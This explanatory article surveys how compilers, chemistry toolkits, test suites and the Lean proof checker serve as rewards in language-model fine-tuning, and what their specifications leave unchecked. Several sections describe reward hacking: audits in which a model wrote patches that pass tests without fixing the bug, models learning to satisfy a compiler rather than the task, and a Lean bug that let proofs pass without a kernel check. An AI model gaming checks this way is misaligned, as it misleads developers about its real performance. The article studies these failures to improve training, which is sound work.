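# Symbolic feedback in language-model fine-tuning and the concepts it leaves unchecked

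## Symbolic checks, fine-tuning and open concepts

Symbolic feedback is a training signal for a language model that comes from a program applying explicit rules. The program can be a compiler that lists the errors in a piece of code, a proof checker, a logic solver, or a script that compares a final answer with an answer key. Developers use such programs during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model that only continues text into one that does a job. The programs take little compute to run and give exact results, but they check only what their rules cover. Most tasks involve something the rules leave out, such as whether a theorem is the one the mathematician had in mind or whether a summary misleads. A model trained against such a program may get better at the checked part of its task and no better, or even worse, at the rest.

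### Three ways to fine-tune

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. This training alone produces a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model before any fine-tuning. When asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights.

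Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The model learns by imitation and, according to Lambert, mostly picks up format and the basics of following instructions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead starts with people comparing responses and marking which they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. The main model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the main model to produce responses that score higher. The method suits goals that nobody can define exactly, such as a pleasant tone. Its weakness is that the reward model is only a learned estimate of what people want.

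Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that estimate with a program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe for the Tülu 3 models and the method's popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Usually, the model writes several responses to a prompt and the program scores each one 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers that of the others. If every response gets the same score, that prompt contributes nothing to training. Because the calculation works for any binary score, regardless of its source, Gupta and Joshi note that the procedure amplifies everything the program accepts, including wrong answers.

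Developers usually combine these methods. A model may learn its manners from human preferences and its algebra from an answer key.

### Checkers and certificates

A checker, which many researchers call a "verifier", is any program or model that accepts, rejects or scores an output. A symbolic checker does this by applying explicit rules. Where no exact rule exists, developers often use a model judge, which is another language model that scores outputs. The judge sometimes uses a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language.

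Every symbolic checker returns a verdict, and many also return a certificate that explains it, such as a compiler's error list or a solver's proof that a set of conditions contradicts itself. Certificates are useful for training because they can show where an error is. If a fifteen-line program fails because line nine uses an undeclared variable, training on the verdict alone penalises all fifteen lines equally, while the error list lets developers penalise line nine. *RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) turns certificates into token-level rewards, which score each piece of the output separately. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) applies a similar idea to Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, whose checker gives both an overall result and feedback on individual steps. Converting certificates into rewards takes some design work, because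 somebody has to decide how heavily to penalise each error in a log.

A certificate gives more detail than a verdict, but it doesn't cover more kinds of error. It locates errors relative to a specification, the formal statement of what counts as correct. If the specification doesn't say which column a program should sort, the certificate won't list sorting the wrong column as an error.

A checker is sound if it never accepts an output that violates its specification. Its coverage is the share of outputs, or of the requirements on them, that it can judge. Soundness and coverage are both relative to the specification, which is easy to forget when someone describes a compiler or a proof checker simply as "sound".

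Suppose a newspaper fine-tunes a model to write accurate summaries of its articles in at most 100 words. The developers write a checker that splits each summary at the spaces, counts the pieces, and accepts the summary if there are 100 or fewer. The checker is sound, because it never accepts a summary with more than 100 pieces. It also returns a verdict on every summary, so it covers all the outputs, but it covers only one of the two requirements because its specification leaves out accuracy. The developers can't tell from the verdicts that accuracy is unchecked.

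Some checkers indicate when their rules can't settle a case. *RvLLM* (2025) describes a system that tests model outputs against rules of domain knowledge and marks each rule True, False or Unknown. This reflects uncertainty better than a forced yes or no, but a training procedure needs a number. If developers count Unknown as a failure, they penalize some good outputs. If they count it as a pass, they reward some bad ones. If they drop those outputs, the model gets no training signal in the area the rules cover poorly.

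### Errors against the intention

The newspaper's checker accepts a 60-word summary that says a company made a profit, though the article reported a loss. It rejects an accurate 98-word summary with three free-standing dashes, because the dashes bring its count to 101 pieces. The checker follows its specification in both cases, but both verdicts are wrong by the newspaper's standard for summaries. The first is a false positive, the acceptance of a wrong output, and the second is a false negative, the rejection of a right one.

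Gupta and Joshi define both errors relative to the reward the designer intends, and they point out that specifying this intention already involves a choice. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning is a success if the designer wants only correct final answers, but a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning. The same checker can therefore have different error rates depending on what the designer intends.

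A small error in a specification can let an incorrect program pass a check. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary language into a formal language. One of its tasks asks for the last position in a list at which a number is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3 the answer is position 1, counting from zero, because 0 is smaller than 6. The model's most common translation allowed the right answer but also allowed −1 for every list, so even a flawless checker using it would pass a buggy program that returns −1 for this list. Of 30 sampled translations, 8 had this fault and 5 were correct, so a majority vote among them would have picked the faulty one.

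Dai and colleagues call such a specification unsound because they measure it against the user's intention. Calling it too loose, and keeping "sound" for checkers, is less confusing. Loose specifications seem to be common. Dai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-5 wrote formal contracts (conditions that a program's inputs and outputs must meet) for short Python tasks. Only 39.5% of the contracts that raised no false alarm on the correct program also rejected every deliberately broken version that the experimenters tried. A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but it can't by itself prove that a formula matches the user's intention, because only the user has access to that intention.

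This also limits what anyone can measure. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses the term "silent false positive" for a semantically incorrect output that the checker accepts. To count these, the experimenters needed a way to tell which outputs were truly correct, so they used a second, stricter checker. They acknowledge that it is a stand-in, and that if it finds no false positives, the result covers only the outputs they generated. Reported error rates for checkers generally measure one judge of correctness against another.

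False positives are the more worrying error for training because they invite reward hacking, a rise in the trained reward that does not come from doing the intended task better. The model can learn to do this from repeated scores, without access to the checker's code, since any trick that happens to earn a 1 becomes more probable. Researchers disagree about how vulnerable symbolic checkers are. Gupta and Joshi report that an earlier survey, by Srivastava and Aggarwal, presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the ground that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. It is true that a model can't get a compiler to accept a syntax error, but this only prevents it from being rewarded for output that violates the specification. The newspaper's model can still be rewarded for short false summaries, because they meet the specification.

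### Where "open concepts" comes from

The question of what symbolic feedback leaves unchecked comes from two remarks in Yang, Shao and colleagues' (2025) survey of ways to combine language models with symbolic reasoning, published in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. In section 6.3, on symbolic feedback, they write that symbolic methods offer "more precise and interpretable verification capabilities" and recommend using them as rewards in reinforcement learning or as extra penalties in supervised fine-tuning. In section 6.2, they list "open concepts" among the significant challenges that remain, along with optimization efficiency and generality, but do not define the phrase.

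Section 6.2 covers a different technology, differentiable logic modules. A neural network learns through small numerical adjustments, each of which must make the result slightly better or worse, but a logical formula is either true or false. A differentiable module replaces true and false with a continuous scale so that logic and network can work together. In one system that Yang and colleagues describe, a language model translates a problem into logical formulas and proposes an initial solution, which a logic layer then adjusts until it meets every constraint. Symbolic feedback doesn't need a differentiable module, because the checker sits outside the model and returns a score. The survey describes this as an advantage.

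The claim that open concepts also cause problems for symbolic feedback is therefore an inference, and not one that Yang and colleagues make. They give it some support in section 3.1, where they say that purely symbolic AI in general is limited by its dependence on precisely defined symbols, which restricts how well it can represent abstract real-world concepts. A symbolic checker is a form of symbolic AI, so it presumably has the same limitation.

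There is also reason to doubt the inference. A logic module that takes part in the reasoning can use only the concepts it represents, but a model scored by an outside checker keeps whatever sense of accuracy or relevance it absorbed from its training text. A concept missing from the checker may go unrewarded without being damaged. Damage seems more likely where the model can earn reward by sacrificing the concept. The 100-word limit is a mild example, since a model may drop qualifications to meet it. How often this happens is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a compiler, a proof checker and a travel planner.

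### Three kinds of openness

For the purpose of judging checkers, a concept is open if a person needs it to judge an output but the checker's rules do not fully define it. A concept can be open for different reasons, which call for different repairs.

The newspaper's checker has no term for accuracy. Dai and colleagues call a formal language "adequate" for an intention if at least one of its formulas expresses that intention correctly. A language that can only count pieces of text is inadequate for accuracy, so writing formulas more carefully won't help. Someone has to add new terms and a way to determine when they apply.

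Suppose the developers add a rule that every number in the summary must also appear in the article. This is a proxy, a measurable property checked in place of the one that matters. The rule will catch invented figures, but it will pass a summary that swaps the profits of two companies and reject one that sensibly rounds 49.8% to 50%. Even the word count is a proxy, because it counts the pieces of text between spaces. A long summary in Chinese, which is written without spaces, could count as a single word. A proxy that works well on ordinary outputs may work badly after training, because training favours outputs that satisfy the proxy, whether or not they have the property that matters.

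The concept of accuracy is unsettled in borderline cases. For example, a summary may repeat a minister's claim faithfully but omit the paragraph in which the reporter refutes it. Experienced editors might disagree about whether that summary is accurate, and better code can't resolve the question until somebody decides whether such omissions count as inaccuracies.

Philosophers have long studied this last kind. Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), William Kneale had suggested it as a translation of Waismann's German phrase for the porosity of concepts. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a predicate as having open texture if there could be an object such that neither the established use of the word nor any fact about the world determines whether the predicate applies.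 Waismann's examples are a cat that grows gigantic or comes back from the dead, and a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation.

Waismann distinguishes open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and people can fix it by agreeing on a threshold; Shapiro and Roberts suggest 1.835 metres. But Waismann writes, in a passage they reproduce, "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Nobody can tell in advance where the next gap will open. Shapiro and Roberts add that gaps often appear when something that speakers took for granted stops being true. "Mother" was clear enough when the same woman normally produced the egg, bore the child and raised it. Checkers rest on similar assumptions, such as that words have spaces between them.

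Not everyone accepts the doctrine. Many philosophers exempt terms such as "gold" because they think science will settle what those terms cover, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann does not satisfactorily distinguish questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The programmer's position is much the same either way, because they have to write the rule before it is settled what the term covers.

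The phrase "open concept" was used earlier in aesthetics. Weitz (1956), in *The Role of Theory in Aesthetics*, calls a concept open if a new case could require a decision about whether to extend it, and closed if one can state necessary and sufficient conditions for applying it. Weitz holds that closed concepts occur only in logic and mathematics, unless people close a concept by stipulation. For Weitz, whether *To the Lighthouse* is a novel is a decision about whether to extend the word, and no list of defining properties can settle it. "Extant Greek tragedy", by contrast, is closed because the set of surviving plays is fixed. Weitz accepts closing a concept for a special purpose, but considers it a mistake to study the closed class and then present the result as a definition of tragedy.

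A specification is a stipulation of this kind. It is harmless and useful to treat "100 pieces or fewer" as the meaning of "short", but treating "every number appears in the article" as the meaning of "accurate" repeats the critic's mistake. This point holds even if Weitz was wrong to claim that art cannot be defined at all. According to *Weitz's Legacy*, later definitions have refuted his argument for that claim by making room for art's openness.

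Reinforcement learning changes one thing in the philosophers' picture, because it can make unforeseen cases common. Waismann's radiating gold is a remote possibility, and critics had to wait for Joyce to write *Finnegans Wake*. A model in training produces thousands of outputs, and the procedure makes those that pass more probable. A case that the author of a rule never considered may be rare at first but can soon become the usual output if it earns reward.

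## Compilers, chemistry software and algebra systems as sources of reward

The rules of C++ determine whether a program is well formed, and a compiler applies them to every program it receives. This check is incomplete when developers use it to train a model for a broader goal, such as writing programs that do what a person asked. Reinforcement Learning via Symbolic Feedback (RLSF), which Jha and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a convenient first case because they tried it on programs, molecules and an arithmetic game, and how closely the check matches the goal differs in each.

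### From certificate to model update

In RLSF, the model receives a prompt and writes a formal object, such as a program or an equation. A symbolic tool analyses the object and returns a certificate. A reward function, which developers write separately for each task, converts the certificate into a number for each token of the output. The proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm then uses these numbers to adjust the model, and the process repeats with the next batch of prompts.

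In PPO, developers train a second network, the value model, alongside the language model. At each token, the value model predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. PPO makes a token more probable in that context if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

The adjustments have to be small. The outputs came from the model as it stood before the update, and they are poor evidence about how a very different model would do. PPO therefore takes the ratio *r* of a token's new probability to its old one and maximises

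min( *r* × *A*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A* )

where *A* is the advantage, ε is a small number such as 0.2, and "clip" holds *r* between the two limits. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further gains nothing. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from the version they started with.

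Standard software for PPO accepts one score for the whole output and attaches it to the last token. Jha and colleagues modified a common library so that every token could have its own reward.

The method requires output in a formal language, so that the tool can parse it, and a tool that can judge the output segment by segment. A segment can be a line, a word, a character or a unit of the grammar. Judging each segment is harder than it sounds, as the experiment with C++ shows.

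### Rewarding C++ programs

Jha and colleagues' task was to turn pseudo-code, a line-by-line description of a program in ordinary language, into C++. They used a dataset of 16,326 accepted solutions to 677 problems from a competitive programming website. To count as correct, an output had to compile and pass the problem's test cases.

If the program doesn't compile, tokens in the lines that the compiler reports as faulty get a reward of 0, and all other tokens get 1. If it does compile, the trainers run it on the tests, and every token gets 1 plus the fraction of tests passed.

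If a ten-line program uses an undeclared variable in line 4, the tokens of line 4 get a reward of 0 and those of the other nine lines get 1. If the model later writes a version that declares the variable, compiles, and passes three of four tests, every token gets 1 + 3/4 = 1.75. If it passed all four, every token would get 2.

The reward scores syntax line by line but behaviour only for the whole program, because the compiler can locate an error on line 4, while a failed test doesn't show which line caused it. If the fourth test fails because line 7 has "less than" where it needs "less than or equal to", the tokens of line 7 still get 1.75, like all the others. A program that compiles but fails every test gets 1 per token, the same as the lines without compiler errors in a program that doesn't compile.

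Jha and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, using either a yes-or-no reward or the token-level reward. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of programs that compiled and the second is the percentage that also passed every test.

| Model | Supervised only | With yes-or-no reward | With token-level reward |
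|---|---|---|---|
| code-gemma-2b | 11.31 / 9.00 | 54.89 / 12.77 | 63.95 / 28.80 |
| stable-code-instruct-3b | 12.04 / 9.96 | 48.43 / 9.22 | 54.27 / 16.09 |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b-base | 2.19 / 1.63 | 19.97 / 3.88 | 38.92 / 14.51 |

These are small models from 2024, with 1.3 to 2.7 billion parameters, and before training none of them produced a program that compiled. GPT-3.5, without training on the task, passed every test on 20.98% of the problems. The scores are out of date, but comparing the columns is still informative.

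Jha and colleagues' comparison can't establish their claim that the token-level feedback produced the gains in the last column, because the two rewards also measured different things. The yes-or-no reward depended only on whether the program compiled, while the token-level reward also took test results into account. In the row for stable-code-instruct-3b, rewarding compilation alone led to four times as many programs compiling, but slightly fewer were fully correct. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the model clearly learned to satisfy the compiler without learning to write more programs that work. Some of the token-level reward's lead probably comes from its use of tests.

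### A game in which the rules are the goal

The Game of 24 gives a cleaner comparison. A player gets four numbers and must reach 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing them, using each exactly once. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one answer is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9).

Jha and colleagues ran their models inside a search procedure called Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several next steps, rates them, and continues from the best five. They trained the models to propose steps, using the algebra program SymPy to find errors. After training with token-level rewards, llama2-7b-chat solved 26% of 100 test games, up from 1%. Training with a yes-or-no reward from the same program left it at 1%. The smaller gemma-2b-it rose from 2% to 17% with token-level rewards and fell to 1% with the yes-or-no reward. GPT-4 solved 69% with the same search and no extra training.

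The yes-or-no reward probably failed because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost all zeros, which leaves it little to learn from. Token-level rewards give the model credit for the parts it gets right.

Unlike chemistry, the game also has practically no open concepts. An answer is correct if it is a valid equation that equals 24 and uses each number once. A program can check all of that, and nobody needs to ask whether the solution is the one the player wanted.

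### Molecules that are valid but wrong

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in SMILES notation, in which ethanol is CCO. Jha and colleagues trained models on three tasks that use these strings: generating a molecule from a description in words, predicting a reaction's product from its ingredients (forward synthesis), and proposing ingredients for a given product (retrosynthesis).

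RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, supplied the syntax check. Its error log lists problems such as unclosed rings, invalid characters and atoms with too many bonds. The reward penalises the character responsible if the log identifies it, and the whole output otherwise.

The rules about content are based on the principle that a reaction can't create atoms. Jha and colleagues had to weaken this principle because the equations in their data are unbalanced and leave out by-products. In forward synthesis, the reward penalises any atoms in the product that were not in the ingredients. In retrosynthesis, the ingredients must supply every atom of the product. In molecule generation, the output must contain the functional group (a characteristic cluster of atoms) that the description mentions.

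These rules don't check which bonds a reaction breaks or whether it would happen at all. Ethanol (CCO) and dimethyl ether (COC) consist of the same atoms in a different arrangement, so the atom rule accepts both or neither. A model could even pass by giving one of the ingredients as the product, since it is a valid molecule and adds no atoms. One of Jha and colleagues' examples for molecule generation is a request for "a red-colored pigment with antibiotic properties". The check can detect a functional group, but not colour or antibiotic activity.

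After token-level training on forward synthesis, galactica-1.3b, a small science model from Meta, produced valid molecules 99.8% of the time, but only 19.8% of its outputs exactly matched the product in the dataset.

Exact match is too strict a measure here. Jha and colleagues deliberately chose inputs with several possible outputs, so some of the mismatches may be good answers that the dataset lists elsewhere or omits. The share of good answers is somewhere between 19.8% and 99.8%, and narrowing that range would take a chemist or a laboratory, because the symbolic check can't do it.

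Despite the gap, the feedback increased exact matches. After supervised fine-tuning alone, 97.7% of galactica's outputs were valid and 8.0% matched exactly. The yes-or-no reward, which here applied the same rules, raised exact matches to 11.7%, and the token-level reward raised them to 19.8%. For the larger mistral-7b, they rose from 7.2% to 10.4% with the yes-or-no reward and to 21.3% with the token-level reward. A reward that can't identify the right product can still help by making impossible products less probable, which leaves more probability for the candidates the model learned from its supervised examples.

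The reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have brought the outputs that still didn't match the listed product much closer to it, though. Jha and colleagues also measured the structural similarity between each output and the listed product, and galactica's average rose only from 56.3% to 60.3%. Since an exact match counts as 100%, the outputs that didn't match must have averaged about 50% both before and after the reinforcement learning.

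### Dense rewards since 2024

Later work has mostly added more checks. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026) combined a grammar check, a linter (a program that flags suspicious or untidy code), unit tests and a penalty for drift into a single reward for each token. After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 65.3% of the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, up from 46.0%.

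Their reward has the same limitation as the C++ reward. They can trace a linter warning to the tokens that caused it, but not a failed test, so they spread the test result evenly over the program. It is also uncertain how much the token-level part contributes, because they did not train a version with one score per program for comparison. They say such studies are still needed. They mention length bias as another open problem, because a longer program may collect more reward if every token brings its own.

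The second experiment used programs that control a simulated robot. Before training, 77 of 80 programs failed with ordinary Python errors, and none ran without a problem. After training, only 11 failed with Python errors and 14 succeeded. Of the rest, 28 broke the simulator's physical constraints, and 27 ran without a problem but did not do the task. Training improved the programs, but a grammar check or a linter would miss a larger share of the remaining failures.

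Other projects use detailed feedback from other tools. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Yifan Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding a coding agent after each step, partly based on how the compiler's list of errors changes. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) uses the graded report of a static analyser, which inspects code without running it. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) describes a teacher model that marks the tokens implementing a security measure, so the token-level reward depends on a learned judgement instead of an explicit rule.

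Better feedback does not always produce a better code-writing model. In *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs*, Sakharova, Anand and Mezini (2025) used symbolic execution to improve the training data for a reward model. Symbolic execution traces a program's possible paths using symbols in place of concrete inputs. The reward model judged code more accurately than the earlier system they compared it with, but the code-writing models trained on its scores performed about as well as those from the earlier system.

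*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the program whenever tests are available. It describes intermediate signals as supplements to test results, which are sparse but come closest to what the user wants. Most of the field has followed this advice, so the quality of the reward now depends heavily on the quality of the tests.

### Tests in place of equivalence

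Jha and colleagues explain in a footnote why they used tests. Ideally, the checker would decide whether the C++ program does the same thing as the pseudo-code, but that problem is undecidable. No algorithm can answer it correctly for every program, even if the pseudo-code is first written in formal logic. For example, a program might run an arbitrary computation and then print the right answer. It is correct only if the computation eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. People can still prove particular programs correct, for instance in Lean, but training requires a verdict on every program the model writes. Jha and colleagues therefore count a program as correct if it passes every test.

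A test suite is a finite list of inputs and expected results, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. How much this matters depends on the suite. The most closely studied example is SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), which must pass tests from the project's own fix.

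In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a language model to write patches that would pass these tests without solving the problem. An early version of the audit produced a widely repeated figure, which Gupta and Joshi give as 28.5% of sampled tasks accepting a patch known to be wrong. Rajan has since corrected it to 22.4%, or 11 of 49 tasks, because the supposedly wrong patches for three of the tasks originally counted were the correct fix.

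The corrected figure also depends on the attacking model and on what counts as a wrong patch. It rises to 57.8% with a stronger attacker, and falls to 21.8% if a patch counts as wrong only when it misbehaves on an input that the problem description mentions, since a patch that differs elsewhere might be a legitimate alternative. The attacker also saw part of the real fix, which a model in training would not see. Without it, the 57.8% drops to 32.0%. The 49 tasks come from only two projects.

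An attacker's success rate shows what the tests allow, but not how often a model that is simply trying to fix a bug gets a wrong patch through. To estimate this, Rajan examined 873 agent runs that other researchers had used to fine-tune a coding model. Those researchers had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. In 19.4% of the runs, the patch behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the problem described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the runs to be wrong fixes. In a newer dataset from NVIDIA, the rate was 2.3%. These labels are rough because no person checked them, but they suggest that ordinary training data contains far fewer false positives than an attacker can find.

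*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests and rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. The rejection rate is higher than Rajan's single-digit rates partly because the data differ and partly because Rajan used a stricter standard for calling a patch wrong.

Adding tests can also cause correct code to be rejected. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of those tests failed on the correct fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Some tests reject working code because they enforce details that the task description never mentions, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes.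 Engineers spent 404 hours producing a repaired version of the benchmark, but Rajan still found wrong patches that passed on 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Training on a leaky test suite

Chuyifei Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether such errors damage the model. Zhang trained two versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 MBPP exercises, rewarding one for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing a different set of about a hundred per exercise. Everything else was identical, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

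The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On exercises that neither version had trained on, the version trained with stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the statistical upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. Two other small models gave similar results.

Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that only the original tests accepted and found that 47.57% were wrong. The training therefore did reward bugs, and the result can't be explained by those programs all being correct. But the untrained model already produced such wrong programs, and they appeared from the first training steps without becoming more common over 400 steps. The model seems to have kept making mistakes it already made, without learning to look for weak tests.

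This is good evidence that not every leak in a reward will spoil the model. It is weaker evidence about large models, because the exercises were short, the training was brief, and a small model may lack the skill to find a shortcut that a stronger one would find. Gupta and Joshi's review includes other cases in which models learned to trigger a checker's errors and their real performance collapsed. Zhang's result does establish that the training reward can mislead developers even when the model is unharmed. Anyone who judged the run by its reward would have overestimated the model's improvement by 8 points.

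### Code that passes and code that maintainers would merge

Even a perfect test suite would check only how code behaves. The maintainers who decide whether to merge a patch into a software project also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the project's conventions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared whether code passes tests with whether a maintainer could merge it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its runs passed the tests. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge without changes. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had missing or incorrect documentation. METR estimated that the passing patches needed another 26 minutes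 of human work on average, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a whole task.

The second study, by METR (2026), was larger and used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models without being told who had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore scaled the merge rates so that 68% counted as 100%. After this adjustment, the models' merge rate was still about 24 percentage points below their test scores, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

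Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were badly written. The merge rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, although many patches moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. As the models improved on the checked part of the task, a larger share of the failures came from the unchecked part, much as in the robot experiment.

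METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review, and that better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. The comparison shows that test scores, which many developers use as a reward, overstate how much of the work is usable. It does not show that training on tests caused the shortfall, because METR did not train any models.

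Some of what maintainers want, such as consistent formatting, could become part of a symbolic reward, and Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues already include a linter. Documentation is harder to check, because a program can confirm that a comment exists but not that it explains anything. The boundary of "mergeable" also seems unsettled, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted.

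The software company Cognition has tried to write that standard down. According to its *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what "mergeable" means for their own projects, which took about 40 hours per task. The benchmark scores each patch against a weighted list of criteria, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that failing any criterion marked as a "blocker" brings the score to zero. By the company's own figures, the benchmark produces 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition acknowledges that grading by such a list is subjective.

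## Lean proofs: the checker verifies the proof, not the choice of statement

A reward from Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, avoids the sampling problem that weakens test suites, because a mathematical proof covers every case. If Lean accepts a complete proof, the theorem holds as stated, but it may not be the theorem that the mathematician had in mind.

### How Lean checks a proof

In most programming languages, types are categories such as "whole number" or "text", and the compiler rejects a program that puts text where a number belongs. Lean extends this idea by treating a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A followed by a proof of B. To prove that "A and B" implies "B and A", a user writes a function that takes such a pair and swaps its parts. If the function returns them in the original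 order, the types don't match and Lean reports an error.

Proofs of serious theorems are too long to write this way, so people and models use tactics, commands such as "simplify" that build the proof object automatically. Tactics are complicated programs and can contain bugs, so Lean sends the finished object to its kernel, a small program that checks each inference against a fixed set of rules. Anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't need to trust the tactic, the person or the model that produced the proof.

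Users can leave gaps in a proof on purpose. If they write "sorry" in place of a proof, Lean accepts the statement with a warning, so they can draft an outline before filling in the details. They can also declare an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so these gaps are easy to find if someone looks.

### Training a prover on Lean's verdicts

A prover is a model that writes formal proofs. A weak prover trained on Lean's verdicts earns almost nothing but zeros, as with the yes-or-no reward in the Game of 24. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by breaking hard theorems into pieces. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, sketched a proof in ordinary language and turned it into a chain of smaller claims in Lean, each with "sorry" in place of its proof. A 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to prove the claims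 one by one. When it proved them all, their proofs combined into a complete proof of a theorem that it couldn't prove in one go. Ren and colleagues used these complete proofs, together with DeepSeek-V3's reasoning, for supervised fine-tuning.

Ren and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning on theorems that were hard for the model but that it could sometimes prove. The model wrote 32 proofs for each theorem, and each proof received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Early in training, they also penalised proofs that left out the planned intermediate claims. The largest version proved 82.4% of the test problems in miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-competition mathematics, with 32 attempts at each problem, and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts.

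This reward ignores Lean's error messages, which show where a proof went wrong and what remains to be proved. *M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses these messages without training a model. Its system translates textbooks into Lean by proposing small edits and checking the file after each one. In the proof-writing stage, it keeps an edit only if the number of errors falls, or if that number stays the same and the number of "sorry" gaps falls. In about three weeks, the system turned 479 pages of mathematics into 153,853 lines of Lean. It also proved 96% of the theorems in the FATE-H benchmark, compared with 80% for an earlier prover.

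It is hard to get an invalid proof past Lean's kernel, but the software around the kernel is less secure. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one tactic report success without a proper kernel check. At least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published proofs depended on this bug. A reward of 1 for such a proof would have encouraged the model to use the bug, but three proofs don't establish that training taught it to. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, and the Lean community has released a stricter program for checking submitted proofs.

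### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

By late 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major research results. *Open No More*, an October 2026 post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts solving 372 major open problems. Some came with Lean proofs, including those on the unique games conjecture and a faster method of multiplying matrices. Fortnow adds that the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Scientific American reports that OpenAI also used Lean to verify its proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds.

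The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced on 26 October, is a good example of what a Lean proof is worth. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant *c* greater than 0 such that every algorithm needs 2^(*cn*) steps. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

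2^O( *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*) )

steps, leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly. The exponent divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any constant *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

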